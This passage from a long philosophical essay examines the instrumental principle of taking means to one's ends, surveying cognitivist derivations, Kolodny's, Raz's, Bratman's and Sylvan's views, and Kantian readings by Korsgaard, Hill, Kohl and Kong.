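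Joseph Raz's view of reasons leads to a similar result even if the ruler could change his mind. Raz held that people have a reason to do anything that would bring them into line with a reason they already have. If the ruler has a reason to be coherent, he has some reason to intend the murder, because doing so would make him coherent. But Raz's principle also implies that hungry people have a reason to kill themselves, because death would end their hunger, just as eating would. Rippon (2011) argues that principles of this kind are false, so the ruler could have a reason to either take the means or give up the end without having a reason to do one rather than the other. Others keep the principle and say that the reason for suicide exists but is so heavily outweighed that nobody would mention it. They can say the same about the ruler's reason for murder.

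Critics also object that, on the wide form, every way of becoming coherent is equally good. A ruler who talked himself out of believing that the murder was necessary, just because he disliked the conclusion, would seem less rational than one who gave up power. A defender can answer that the first ruler breaks a different requirement, against dropping well-supported beliefs for convenience. A harder objection to answer is that someone who gives up an end seems to have escaped the requirement rather than complied with it.

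### From intending to believing

The wide form closely resembles a requirement on beliefs, and cognitivists try to derive it from one. In *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, Brunero sets out the derivation using the example of a traveller who intends to go to New York this afternoon. She believes that she will go only if she intends to buy an airplane ticket, but she does not intend to buy one.

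1. She intends to travel to New York this afternoon.
2. Anyone who intends to do something believes that she will do it, so the traveller believes that she will travel to New York.
3. She also believes that she will travel to New York only if she intends to buy a ticket.
4. Rationality requires that anyone who believes one thing, and believes that if it is true then so is another, also believes the other. Philosophers call this requirement *closure*.
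5. The traveller must therefore believe that she intends to buy a ticket, or stop believing that she will go, or stop believing that going depends on intending to buy a ticket.

If she stops believing she will go, she no longer intends to go, because intending involves believing. If she stops believing she needs to intend to buy a ticket, she is no longer neglecting a means she thinks necessary. So the derivation accounts for two of the three ways she could become coherent. It also explains why people need not take the means to what they merely wish for, since someone who merely wishes she were in New York does not believe she will be there tonight.

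The third way causes trouble because closure requires the traveller only to *believe* that she intends to buy a ticket, not to intend it. Suppose she remembers thinking about tickets this morning and wrongly concludes that she decided to buy one. Her beliefs satisfy closure, but she still does not intend to take the means. Kieran Setiya has tried to solve this problem by arguing that a false belief about one's own intentions is itself irrational in this situation. But a false belief does not usually make a person incoherent, so he needs to show why this one does.

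Wallace argues that people cannot be very badly mistaken about what they intend. If the traveller sincerely went on believing that she intended to buy a ticket, the belief would start to shape her planning as an intention does. People also do not seem rationally required to act on intentions they have no access to. Someone with an unconscious intention to avenge a childhood slight does not seem irrational for doing nothing about it. This argument works well for settled plans, but less well for the traveller's brief mistake. Brunero suggests that a cognitivist could accept that she is not irrational until she notices the mistake. A person who does not know what the means are is not irrational for failing to take them, so perhaps the same is true of a person who does not know what she intends.

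### The forgetful cyclist

The derivation also depends on the claim that people believe they will do whatever they intend. Bratman described a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookstore on the way home. He knows that once he is riding he tends to go on "autopilot", so he has no belief about whether he will stop. Suppose he also believes he will get there only if he intends, at the right moment, to turn down Bookstore Lane. If he does not form that intention, he seems just as incoherent as the traveller. But the derivation does not apply to him, because he does not believe he will stop.

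Gilbert Harman's defence was that people in such cases intend only to try. The cyclist can believe that he will try to stop at the bookstore even if he doubts that he will stop. Brunero replies that this preserves the claim that people believe they will do what they intend, but the requirement to intend the necessary means then no longer applies. The cyclist may remember that he tried last time and failed because he did not intend to turn at the right moment. He therefore does not think he needs that intention in order to try, and if trying is his only end, he is not neglecting a necessary means to it. Similarly, a man who intends to lift a heavy log off his porch may know that he has to bend his knees to lift it, but that he can try without bending them.

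David Velleman proposed that "intend" can mean either having a plan, which involves believing one will carry it out, or having a goal, which does not involve this belief. But people who have a goal in this sense can also be incoherent about the means. The man with the log is incoherent if he has the goal of lifting it, thinks he must bend his knees, and does not intend to bend them.

Velleman also argued that there could be no requirement to take the means without the belief that one will do what one intends. If he plans to fly to Chicago on Tuesday but knows that he often forgets his trips, he sees no reason why he should have to buy a ticket that he may well waste. Brunero answers that Velleman doesn't have to buy it, because the wide form of the requirement also allows him to give up the trip, as it would if he were sure of going but decided that the fare was too high.

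Brunero gives an example of intentions that are irrational together even though the person need not believe that each will succeed. A farmer grows five kinds of fruit and each day picks four at random to take to market. A shopper who knows this can think, of each fruit, that he is more likely than not to buy it. But if he intends to buy all five, his intentions conflict with his knowledge that only four will be there.

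### Weaker links between intention and belief

Cognitivists can try to rely on a weaker belief. Wallace held that people who intend to do something must at least believe that it is *possible* for them to do it. Someone who doesn't believe that global warming could stop immediately can still want it to, but cannot intend to stop it immediately. Wallace's condition fits the cyclist, who thinks he might stop at the bookstore. On Wallace's account, the traveller believes that it is possible for her to go to New York, that this is possible only if she intends to buy a ticket, and that she does not intend to buy one. These beliefs cannot all be true.

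Brunero doubts that people always believe that what they intend is possible. Someone might intend to go shopping this evening without knowing whether the only mall in town is open. People do form such intentions, even if doing so may be poor planning.

He also argues that Wallace misdescribes what the traveller believes about the ticket. She believes that she cannot go to New York without intending to buy one. If she doesn't intend to buy one, it follows that she will not go, but not that she *could* not have gone. Similarly, one can consistently believe that Hank could go to Nashville, that he cannot go there without going to Tennessee, and that he is not going to Tennessee.

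Wallace meant "possible" in a looser sense, relative to what people take for granted when they plan. For example, he assumes that he can reach his office by eleven only if he drives, although a helicopter could in principle pick him up. This may remove the logical problem, but Brunero thinks it creates another. A traveller who sees that she does not intend to buy a ticket may regard the trip as ruled out. On Wallace's view she would then not intend to go, so she could never notice that she was being incoherent.

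Robert Binkley's version assumes even less, only that people who intend to do something do not believe that they won't do it. The traveller believes that she does not intend to buy a ticket, and that if she does not intend to, she will not go. Closure requires her to conclude that she will not go or to give up one of those beliefs. If she draws the conclusion, she stops intending to go.

G. E. M. Anscombe's examples count against even this claim. A prisoner may be determined not to break down under torture while being as certain as he can be that he will break down. Brunero replies that the prisoner may intend only to hold out for as long as he can, which he does not think impossible. Brunero's own version of cognitivism requires only that people who intend something are not *certain* that they will fail. He argues that people form intentions to settle a question and to guide further planning,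 and that neither makes much sense for something a person is certain will not happen. He considers this the best version of cognitivism but still rejects it.

His main objection is that cognitivism gives the wrong account of how people should resolve the conflict. When beliefs conflict, we should use the evidence to decide which one to revise. The traveller can usually tell by introspection what she intends, so she has excellent evidence that she does not intend to buy a ticket and none that she does. If she is sure that she must intend to buy one in order to go to New York, she should conclude that she will not go. Cognitivism therefore implies that people who notice they are neglecting the means should nearly always give up the end. Ordinarily we think they may either give up the end or take the means, and if either seems better, it is taking the means.

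The burning hotel shows how serious this problem is. The guest can tell that he does not intend to go through the window, and he knows what will happen if he stays. If his only fault were in his beliefs, he could correct it by concluding that he is about to die. He would then no longer be at fault, but he would also no longer intend to live, and he would burn to death.

A cognitivist might answer that the guest's evidence about his intentions is not fixed, since he could change it by forming the intention to go through the window. This is correct, but he would form that intention because he means to live, not because the evidence shows he already intends to escape. To explain why he should change the facts about himself rather than just record them, we need to consider him as someone deciding what to do.

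Cognitivism leaves other practical failures unexplained. It is irrational to intend both to go to a game and not to go, but on Wallace's account these intentions involve the beliefs that going is possible and that not going is possible, which are consistent. Brunero notes that nobody has given a cognitivist explanation of why it is irrational to believe that one ought to do something but not intend to do it.

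Even if the derivation had worked, mechanists would still have to explain what counts as a misfire in belief, because closure is itself a requirement that people can violate, as Lewis Carroll's Tortoise does. Raz also doubted that inconsistent beliefs always call for a change. A paradox can leave someone with beliefs that cannot all be true, but no particular belief that they ought to give up.

### Does incoherence break a real requirement?

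Niko Kolodny accepts that incoherent people have made a mistake somewhere, but thinks that coherence only *seems* to be a requirement with authority over them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument for the first claim. If the traveller is not going to intend to buy a ticket, she has evidence that she will not reach New York. Her intention to go there is therefore pointless and has some disadvantage. She would do better to have neither intention. It may be better still to have both, but her current combination is never the best available.

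If she can recognise this, she ought to work out which change to make. Once she has, she believes she has decisive reason to make it. Kolodny thinks when we tell her she is being irrational, we are pointing out something she already believes about her reasons. The demand feels authoritative because she thinks those reasons are real, although she may be mistaken.

Kolodny's account has difficulty with cases in which people seem to put something right by going against their own judgement. Suppose a woman intends to kill her boss and knows that she ought to give up this intention. Instead, she decides to poison the office coffee, which she believes is necessary for the murder. She has acted against both her reasons and her beliefs about them, but she seems to have satisfied a requirement that she was violating before, and Kolodny's account does not explain what that requirement is.

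Mechanists may like Kolodny's account because it leaves them one fewer norm to explain. They would need only a disposition to follow one's own judgements about reasons in its place, though that disposition can misfire too. The account also relies on there being facts about what people have reason to do, which a description of their minds may not settle. A mechanist who can already explain those facts can accept the account, though the coffee case still counts against it. Other mechanists would have to explain those facts instead of the norm.

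Raz (2005) was sceptical in a different way. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, he denied that there is a distinctive form of rationality concerned with means and ends. He gave the example of a teacher who shows weakness of will because he believes that he ought to care how well he teaches but does not care. If the teacher does care, and believes that good teaching requires detailed comments on his students' essays, but does not write any, he shows the same weakness. It now affects the means instead of the end, but Raz saw no need for a special kind of rationality to explain the difference.

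Raz also held that having an end does not give a person a reason to pursue it. Broome (2005) agrees in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, where he finds it incredible that people could create such a reason just by adopting an end. Raz still thought that something is wrong with the teacher who neglects his comments. He thought that incoherence shows that people's rational capacities are functioning poorly, much as misreading a sign may show poor eyesight. Capacities that work well are useful because they tend to lead people to do what they have reason to do, but this does not give people a reason to be coherent every time. For example, if someone cannot shake off an intention to kill his boss, there is nothing good about his choosing the means efficiently.

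In *Comment on Raz*, Wallace accepts that instrumental rationality is part of functioning well as an agent but denies that this fully explains the principle's normative significance. Telling the traveller that she is incoherent gives her a problem to resolve, whereas telling people that their eyesight is poor does not tell them to see differently.

Raz's view may seem to suit mechanists, who already judge hearts and eyes by how well they function, but they may reach different verdicts from his if they explain the value of good functioning by survival. Raz explained it by its connection to reasons. Freezing in the face of danger, for example, may have helped our ancestors survive. If so, a hotel guest who froze in danger might be functioning exactly as he evolved to, even though he was neglecting the means to his end. Mechanists can therefore keep the comparison with eyesight only if they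 accept Raz's account of reasons or give up some of his judgements about who is functioning well.

### Self-governance and acting for the sake of something

Bratman thinks people have a reason to be coherent on every occasion, and his account begins with planning. According to *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of one of his later books, he holds that certain demands are part of what plans are. People need a special reason to abandon a plan they have adopted, they have to fill in the details when the time comes, and they must be able to carry out all their plans together. On Bratman's view, people who intend an end and neglect the means fail to govern themselves on that occasion, and everyone has a reason to govern themselves.

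This gives Bratman an answer to the case of the ruler who cannot change his mind. If the ruler is stuck with his intention to stay in power, he cannot govern himself in this matter. He therefore loses his reason to be coherent, and that reason cannot give him a reason to intend the murder. Bratman admits that the ruler is still irrational if he neglects the means, so on this view rationality can require something that a person has no reason to do. Brunero objects that a ruler who does not know his intention is fixed might deliberate carefully and then decide on the murder. That looks like self-governance, and if it is, the ruler again has a reason to intend the murder.

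A mechanist can treat most of Bratman's account as psychology, because it describes how plans guide people over time. The reason to govern oneself is harder to accommodate. If it comes from a desire for self-governance, it is just another end, which leads back to the practical version of Carroll's regress. Jonathan Way has suggested a more modest reason, that intending an end without the means wastes mental effort on monitoring progress that will never come. A mechanist could measure this wasted effort. But other considerations can outweigh a small amount of it, whereas people who neglect necessary means seem to violate a requirement however little effort they waste.

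In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan would replace the instrumental principle. Sylvan thinks that practical thought has a structure of its own, which neither reasons nor requirements on belief can explain, but denies that this structure is instrumental. When someone builds a toy house from blocks for fun, laying a block is part of building the house, and buying the blocks puts them in a position to build it. Sylvan counts neither as a means, reserving the word for things people use to bring about a result.

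Sylvan also argues that it is alienating to treat one's own actions purely as means, as a factory worker might who sees no value in the work apart from the pay, and that rationality should not require alienation. Sylvan does not think that usefulness could give rationality its value either. On Sylvan's view, being rational always makes an intention better in some way, but an intention would be no better merely for being the kind of thing that leads to an end, just as a cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine.

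Sylvan replaces means and ends with actions that people do *for the sake of* what they value. Someone who values equality and liberty might intend to treat others as democratic equals for the sake of those values. Narrower intentions would follow because they are parts of living that way or preconditions for it.

Some of this disagreement is about the word "means". If a means can be a part of an end or can clear the way for it, the builder of the toy house is taking means, and it would be incoherent to intend to build the house while refusing to lay any blocks. The argument from alienation is about more than words, but it seems too general. A patient may value sitting in a dentist's chair only because it will stop a toothache, without the visit being alienating in any troubling sense. Sylvan also has to deny that people show practical rationality when they skilfully pursue ends they do not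 value, though Wallace thinks they can.

A mechanist could accept the structure Sylvan describes, because it consists of relations among a person's own values, beliefs and intentions. But Sylvan also claims that being part of this structure necessarily makes an attitude better, and a causal description of the attitudes doesn't explain why it would. Without that claim, Sylvan's account can't explain why rationality matters.

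### Attitudes that cannot all succeed

Brunero's own, less demanding proposal is based on what it takes for each attitude to succeed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A belief succeeds if it is true, and an intention succeeds if the person carries it out. The traveller believes she will reach New York only if she intends to buy a ticket. As long as she does not intend to buy one, either that belief is false or her intention to go will fail. She resembles a person with contradictory beliefs in that at least one of her attitudes must fail, but her practical failure does not have to be a failure of belief.

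Broome had earlier used a similar idea, describing intending as being set to make something true, so that the logic of what people intend and believe applies directly to their intentions. Wallace objected that this covers too much. In autumn he cannot drive to class without crushing acorns, but he does not have to intend to crush them. Brunero's proposal avoids the problem because it concerns means that people believe they must *intend*, and the acorns will break whether or not Wallace intends it.

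Mechanists can accept nearly all of this, since whether the traveller reaches New York and whether her belief about the ticket is true are ordinary matters of fact. But guaranteed failure is not always a fault. A sensible person may believe that at least one of her many beliefs is false, which guarantees that they are not all true. Brunero therefore has to explain why guaranteed failure is irrational when someone neglects a necessary means. A mechanist also has to explain why an intention that is never carried out has failed, but a sugar lump that never dissolves has not. Part of the answer must lie in what it is to intend something. Kant looked for it there when he held that a rational person who wills an end also wills the indispensable means.

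## Did Kant assign means-ends reasoning to nature or to freedom?

Kant's claim about willing ends and means seems to make instrumental rationality part of the will. But he also wrote that rules of skill are only applied knowledge of nature, and that a being could reason superbly about means without suspecting that a moral law exists. Nature, for Kant, is the realm in which every event follows from earlier ones under causal laws, and freedom is the power of reason to determine action by laws it gives itself. If means-ends reasoning belongs wholly to nature, then desire and causal knowledge may be enough for it after all.

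### Skill, prudence and morality

Kant wrote in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act on its own idea of a law. He called this capacity the will and identified it with practical reason. Because human beings do not always do what reason tells them is good, its principles take the form of *imperatives* for them, which contain an "ought". Kant thought that the same objective laws apply to God, but not as imperatives, because God would do what is good anyway. He therefore accepted something like the error condition for imperatives but not for the laws behind them.

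Kant called an imperative *hypothetical* if it presents an action as necessary for something else that a person wills or might will, and *categorical* if it presents the action as necessary in itself. Some hypothetical imperatives are rules of skill, which serve ends that a person may or may not have. Kant observed that a physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing a victim are equally good as instructions, since each achieves its aim perfectly. He added that parents teach their children all sorts of skills because they cannot know which ends the children will have, and that they commonly neglect to teach them which ends are worth having.

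Other hypothetical imperatives are counsels of prudence, which concern how to become happy. Kant thought that all human beings seek happiness by natural necessity but that nobody can say exactly what would make them happy. Wealth might bring worry and envy, and a long life might be miserable. Experience shows only that moderate eating, thrift and politeness usually help, so counsels of prudence are, strictly speaking, advice rather than commands.

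### How can an analytic truth be a command?

Kant thought that rules of skill hardly needed explaining. He wrote that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means in his power, "insofar as reason has decisive influence on his actions". He called this claim *analytic*, meaning that it only spells out what a concept already contains. Willing something as one's own effect already includes thinking of oneself as causing it, and so as using means.

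Kant's example was dividing a line into two equal parts. We learn from geometry that a reliable way to do this involves drawing two arcs from the ends of the line. That is a *synthetic* truth, because the idea of halving a line does not contain it. But Kant thought it *analytic* that if I fully will the result, and know that I can get it only by drawing the arcs, I also will the drawing. A rule of skill thus combines a synthetic truth about how to produce something with an analytic link between willing the end and willing the means.

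An analytic truth has no exceptions, so it is a puzzling basis for a command. If willing an end includes willing the known means, then the guest in the burning hotel does not really will to live, and nobody can violate the imperative. Finlay accepts this, but Kant can't easily do so, because he held that imperatives apply to a will that may not follow them.

The usual solution relies on Kant's qualification about the influence of reason. On this reading, he was describing what a fully rational person does, which becomes an "ought" for people who are less than fully rational. The guest can then will to live and still fail to will the means. But the solution needs a further premise, that people ought to do what a fully rational person would do. It also analyses the concept of a rational person, whereas Kant said he was analysing the willing of an end.

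Some readers instead think Kant is describing what willing is, and that the qualification allows for people who have not worked out the means. A rule of skill would then help someone who wants to halve a line but does not know how. This reading fits Kant's remarks about analysis better, but it makes the guest's case impossible again, since he knows about the window.

In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard (2024) thinks it is misleading to call particular hypothetical imperatives analytic, because this suggests that nobody could fail to conform to them. She prefers a *constitutive account*, on which commitment to the instrumental principle is part of what it is to will an end. Attempts at willing can fail by this standard, just as someone can add badly and still be adding. On this account, the guest is trying to will his escape but doing so defectively. The account keeps the close link that Kant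 saw and allows for error, but it gives up the idea that the link holds without exception.

### Rules of skill as applied science

In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant complained that people had counted statecraft, housekeeping, etiquette and dietary advice as practical philosophy merely because they are full of instructions. In an introduction that he left unpublished, he compared such instructions to the solution to the problem of how long a lever's arms must be for a given force to balance a given weight. The solution is phrased as an instruction, but its content is a law of mechanics, that the lengths of the arms are inversely proportional to the force and the weight. To balance a weight with a fifth of the force, for example, one makes the arm on the force's side five times as long. The instruction adds only that we could bring the balance about by choice.

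Kant concluded in the published introduction that rules of skill and prudence "must be counted only as corollaries of theoretical philosophy". Among these rules he included even advice on happiness and on controlling one's emotions. He saw the will that follows such rules as one natural cause among many. It works through concepts, whereas lifeless matter works through mechanism and animals through instinct. Kant called these rules *technically practical* and considered them mere precepts. He thought that only *morally practical* rules, which rest on freedom, were laws and deserved their own branch of philosophy.

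Kant added that it does not matter whether the cause lies in someone's will or in the things themselves. If the will follows only its insight into how things work, its principles are no different from those of natural science.

This is strong evidence that Kant did not think skill needed a special body of principles, but weaker evidence that he thought natural science could explain everything about taking means. An engineer who knows the law of the lever but has no interest in balancing anything makes no mistake by leaving the lever alone. If another engineer with the same knowledge of mechanics intends to balance the weight, knows that the arm must be longer and does nothing about it, she does seem to make a mistake. In the *Groundwork*, Kant meant the analytic link between willing the end and willing the means to account for this difference. His comparison with the lever concerns the *content*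 of an instruction, and he allowed that its form is different. But he counted the will itself as natural "insofar as it can be determined through natural incentives", which suggests that when desire supplies the end, the step from end to means may belong to nature too.

### The turnspit and the calculating being

Kant used the phrase "mechanism of nature" more broadly than Malcolm used "mechanism". In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), it covers any series of events in which each follows necessarily from earlier ones under causal laws, even if the things involved are not material machines. Kant distinguished an automaton moved by matter (*automaton materiale*) from one moved by ideas (*automaton spirituale*, a phrase he took from Leibniz). If human freedom consisted only in being moved by one's own ideas, he wrote, it would be no better than the freedom of a turnspit, a meat-roasting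 device that keeps turning by itself once wound up.

*Spontaneity and Contingency*, a paper on Kant's account of free agency, explains the comparison by distinguishing relative from absolute spontaneity. A turnspit or a clock has relative spontaneity, because it runs on an internal principle that something else put there. A person would also have only relative spontaneity if her actions came from desires and beliefs that were all caused by things beyond her control. Kant thought that real freedom requires absolute spontaneity, the power to determine oneself independently of any outside cause, however remote.

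The man on the ladder could be an *automaton spirituale*, an automaton moved by ideas, if earlier events caused the desire and belief that made him climb. It would still be true that he climbed to get his hat, and Kant could accept this while objecting that he was not free. But this does not answer Malcolm, who was worried about explanations that leave out purposes altogether, because the causal history of such an automaton still includes ideas.

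In a footnote to *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793) that Korsgaard quotes, Kant described a more sophisticated being. He wrote that the most rational being in the world might still need the objects of its inclinations to move it to choose. It might reflect in the most rational way on the means of getting the greatest sum of these objects "without thereby even suspecting the possibility" of an absolute moral law. He added that if the law were not given to us from within, no amount of subtle reasoning would produce it.

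The footnote is the closest Kant comes in these texts to saying that desire, causal knowledge and cleverness are enough for reasoning about means. The being it describes does more than Hume's agent, whose reason only directs an existing impulse, because it compares its inclinations and works out an overall goal. But the footnote leaves open whether the being is required to take the means to that goal. If it settled on a goal, knew what the goal required and then did nothing, it might be violating a principle, or it might only be breaking down, like a turnspit whose spring has snapped.

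### Is there a general Hypothetical Imperative?

Thomas Hill argued in *The Hypothetical Imperative* (1973) that behind the particular rules lies a single general principle, that one ought to take the means to one's ends. As Korsgaard reports, Hill thought that any fully rational person would follow this principle and that establishing it requires no premises about what human beings happen to desire. But he classed it as hypothetical, because it prescribes nothing specific until we know what a person's ends are.

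Korsgaard agrees that there is such a principle but denies that it is hypothetical, since it applies to all rational beings unconditionally. She suggests that the difficulty arises partly because Kant used "hypothetical imperative" for only half of a sentence. "You ought to exercise" holds only for people who will to be healthy or have another end that requires exercise, whereas "If you will to be healthy, you ought to exercise" holds for everyone with a body like ours, including people who don't care about their health.

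Korsgaard also assigns the instrumental principle to freedom. She derives two standards from the idea that to act is to be a cause oneself. Following the instrumental principle makes people's actions effective, and following principles they have chosen for themselves makes the effects their own. She thinks both standards come from the nature of rational action, so it would be a mistake to derive one from desire and the other from reason.

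Korsgaard thinks Kant wrongly supposed that people's motive for taking the means comes from their desire for the end. Someone with a duty to stay healthy has a reason to exercise even if he has no desire for health, whereas someone who merely desires health may also desire to exercise but is not required to unless he makes health his end. She finds the same confusion between desiring an end and willing it in Kant's remarks about happiness. No imperative follows if nature only makes us want happiness, but if nature makes us will it, then nature sets one of our ends, and Kant insisted elsewhere that we choose all our ends freely.

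This argument is persuasive as philosophy, but Korsgaard herself cites the footnote about the calculating being as proof that Kant never accepted her view.

Kohl (2018), in *Kant's Critique of Instrumental Reason*, rejects the general Hypothetical Imperative. On this reading, Kant did not think that instrumental reason could be a source of objectively necessary laws, and the moral law is the only objective law of practical reason. Kant's texts give this reading considerable support. He called technical rules mere precepts, and he wrote in the *Groundwork* that only the categorical imperative can count as a practical law, because a person can escape any other precept by giving up the aim it serves.

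A defender of Hill can reply that giving up the aim frees a person from the particular precept but not from the general principle. Someone who stops willing to be healthy no longer has to exercise, and giving up that aim is one way to comply with the wide form of the principle. This reply has some force, but Kant did not draw this distinction when he explained why other precepts are not laws.

Suppose Kant's poisoner fully intends the murder, knows that he must buy arsenic, and never gets round to it. On Hill's reading, he violates a requirement of reason, though he could comply with it by dropping the plan. On Kohl's reading, his failure to buy the arsenic violates no objective law, and the law that does apply to him forbids the murder. Korsgaard also holds that a hypothetical imperative commands only when both the end and the means are morally permissible, so on her view nothing commands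 him to buy the arsenic. Many people would still say that he is being irrational by his own standards, and Hill's reading accounts for this most easily.

In *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives*, Kong (2012) takes a position between these. Kong traces instrumental norms partly to standards of practical efficacy and partly to standards of good theoretical cognition, by which reason finds out how things are. We rely on theoretical cognition in setting ends, because a person can want a particular thing only if she has some concept of it and has learned from experience what pleases her. We also rely on it in choosing means. Kant left it to theoretical reason to estimate whether the will has enough power to bring about its object, which requires knowledge of causal laws.

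Kong accuses Korsgaard of changing the subject of Kant's analysis. Kant claimed that willing an *end* contains willing the means, but Korsgaard looks for the requirement to take the means in what it is to be a rational *agent*. Kong also thinks morality can criticise a person's schemes with full authority only if it is independent of the reasoning that went into them. On this view, hypothetical imperatives recommend actions rather than strictly command them.

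Kong's account works best for someone like the driver on the wrong interstate to Memphis, who has misjudged the facts. It works less well for the hotel guest. Kong writes that people who fail to respond appropriately to their situation are either not aware enough of their surroundings or lack the relevant experience, but neither is true of the guest. We could fault him only by the standards of practical efficacy, which theoretical cognition does not supply.

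### What follows for the sufficiency question

If the instrumental principle comes from rational agency, as Hill and Korsgaard hold, then a list of someone's desires and causal beliefs cannot explain why she must take the means to her ends. A mechanist would have to explain what it is to will something. Hill's principle does not obviously rule out such an explanation, since every fully rational person might follow the principle and also be an entirely physical system.

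Korsgaard sets a higher standard. She follows Kant in holding that reasoning is an activity and that nobody can observe activity as such, even in herself, because introspection reveals only one thought following another. Some other cause, rather than our reasoning, might therefore make our thoughts and movements follow a rational sequence. Someone like this might match a real reasoner in every thought and movement. If that is possible, the answer to the sufficiency question is no.

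She denies that this doubt could make any difference to what we do. Imagine knowing that an electronic device in your brain will determine all your thoughts today. You decide to work, then realise that the device must have made you decide this. You rebel and decide to go shopping, but the device must have caused that decision too. Trying to outguess it will never help you make up your mind, so you have to ignore it and choose as if you were free.

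This shows that people cannot replace deliberating with a causal account of their own deliberation, but not that the account leaves anything out. A mechanist can agree that anyone deciding what to do must treat the question as open, and add that a complete description of the person's brain would include their treating it as open.

Kohl's reading suits a mechanist better because it leaves no objective law of instrumental reason to explain. On this reading, a full account of the calculating being's inclinations, its causal beliefs and how it combines them would include everything Kant counted as a law of skill. But the reading does not imply that Kant thought human planning was a natural mechanism. According to *Spontaneity and Contingency*, Kant held that people who act against reason's standards still act freely. Their ability to go wrong is a shortfall in their power to follow reason, not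 a further power. A man who neglects his duty to pursue his own happiness would therefore be exercising freedom, though badly. The calculating being, which has no moral law to follow or neglect, would lack this freedom.

On Kong's reading, the sufficiency question depends largely on theoretical cognition. That alone does not assign it to nature, because a science of nature is not itself an event in nature. The law of the lever describes how bodies behave, whereas an engineer's judgement about the lever can be correct or mistaken, well founded or careless. Kant thought that people determine themselves by reason when they judge as well as when they act. Calling skill a corollary of theory therefore moves the question from action to judgement, as cognitivism did, and a mechanist must still explain what makes a judgement go wrong.

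Kant's texts are stronger evidence against a second law of practical reason than for a purely causal account of taking means. They assign to nature the facts that make something a means. They are much less clear about what is wrong with a person who knows those facts, has the end and does nothing. The hardest case is the calculating being, which gets all its ends from inclination and knows of no principle for deciding which ends to adopt. If Korsgaard was right to argue in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that the instrumental principle cannot stand alone, such a being could work out the means to everything it wanted without ever being required to take them.

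## Can there be a requirement on means without any requirement on ends?

Kant's calculating being gets all its ends from inclination. Suppose it decides to build a boat, knows that it must buy timber, and never buys any. It seems to violate the instrumental principle, whether or not it had a good reason to want a boat. Korsgaard denied that such a being could violate the principle. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* she argued that people are required to take the means to their ends only if there are also norms about which ends to adopt. She therefore considered it incoherent to say, as many philosophers do, that practical reason requires only that people take the means to their ends.

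This dispute matters to mechanists because "Take the means to your ends" looks like the one practical norm they could explain by people's desires and facts about cause and effect. A norm that prescribed ends would be much harder to explain that way.

### Korsgaard's argument

Korsgaard reached her conclusion by rejecting two other explanations of why people have to take the means to their ends. In outline, she argued as follows:

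1. A practical principle must be able both to guide people and to move them. It can guide them only if they could go against it, and it can move them only if accepting it makes a difference to what they do.
2. Empiricists such as Hume can explain how people come to be moved, because wanting an end makes people want the means. But empiricists treat a person's end as whatever he wants most, and they judge what he wants most by what he does. Nobody could then have an end and neglect the means, so the principle guides no one.
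3. Realists, who hold that it is simply a fact that people ought to take the means, can explain how people go wrong. But because of Carroll's regress, they cannot explain how knowing this fact moves anyone to act.
4. The principle can both guide and move people if willing an end *is* committing oneself to taking the means. A person can break this commitment, but she needs no further fact to connect it to what she does.
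5. A commitment is more than the fact that someone is about to pursue something, since no requirement follows from that fact alone. She must regard the end as having a claim on her that lasts when she no longer feels like pursuing it.
6. Some norm must therefore govern the adoption of ends, or nobody has to take the means to them.

In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard (1999) objected that the empiricist's "ought" only expresses a prediction. On the empiricist view, telling a man that he ought to see a dentist means only that he would go if he understood that his happiness depended on it. We use the same "ought" when we say that someone who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now. If they aren't home, our prediction was wrong, but they may have done nothing wrong. Korsgaard added that even if we could reliably predict that people would cry and stamp their feet when criticised, we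 would not conclude that reason requires them to.

Her second step relies on identifying people's ends with what they do. Donald Hubin, in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, agrees that if this were right, nobody could neglect the means to their ends. Some economists have held that people's preferences simply are their choices, or their dispositions to choose. Hubin imagines a spa where it costs a dollar to enter each room. Arnold moves from the Jacuzzi to the sauna, then to the pool, then back to the Jacuzzi. He ends up where he started, three dollars poorer, but nobody thinks he has been irrational. A person who pays a dollar to swap B for C, another to swap A for B, and a third to swap C for A shows the same pattern of behavior. If her choices determine what she prefers, she cannot be irrational either.

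Hubin concludes that we should reject this account of preference, not the Humean view that people's reasons depend on their desires and values. A Humean who treats a desire as a disposition can allow for it to misfire, but still has to explain why misfiring is a fault.

Korsgaard's fifth step is the most important because it takes her from means to ends. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* quotes two versions of the instrumental principle that she compared. On the first, you have a reason to take the means to an end if you *have a reason* to pursue it, and on the second, if you *are going to* pursue it. Korsgaard objected that the second version derives a reason from a mere fact about what you will do. The first avoids this, but only by assuming a reason for the end, which the instrumental principle cannot supply.

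This objection is convincing if the instrumental principle is meant to give people reasons. But the wide form of the principle forbids only an incoherent combination of attitudes, so it does not imply that the calculating being has any reason to buy timber. We can still ask what is wrong with that combination. Brunero's answer is that the attitudes cannot all succeed, and if he is right, this would be true whatever the end was.

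The strength of the conclusion is also unclear. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* quotes a passage in which Korsgaard wrote that there can be no hypothetical imperatives without categorical ones, then weakened this to a need for principles that direct us to certain ends, and then to a need for "something which gives normative status to our ends". The last claim is much weaker than the first. Korsgaard herself considered a kind of heroic existentialist, who binds himself to an end only because he has chosen it. If his choice can give the end its status, then the calculating being may need only to make choices, and there need be no end that reason requires everyone to have.

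### Is choosing an end making a law?

Two separate claims support Korsgaard's view of willing. One is that willing is self-legislation, or giving oneself a law. The other is that someone who constantly failed to follow through on her ends would not be an agent.

The claim about self-legislation starts from a contrast between doing something and having it happen to you. For Korsgaard, drawing a conclusion is like jumping off a cliff, while merely being caused to believe it is like falling off. Someone who believes two premises and what follows from them, but has never noticed the connection, has not reasoned to the conclusion. Similarly, a desire might move a person's limbs without her deciding anything. Korsgaard thought we can distinguish a person's choice from the force of her desires only if choosing involves accepting a general principle about what gives her a reason to act.

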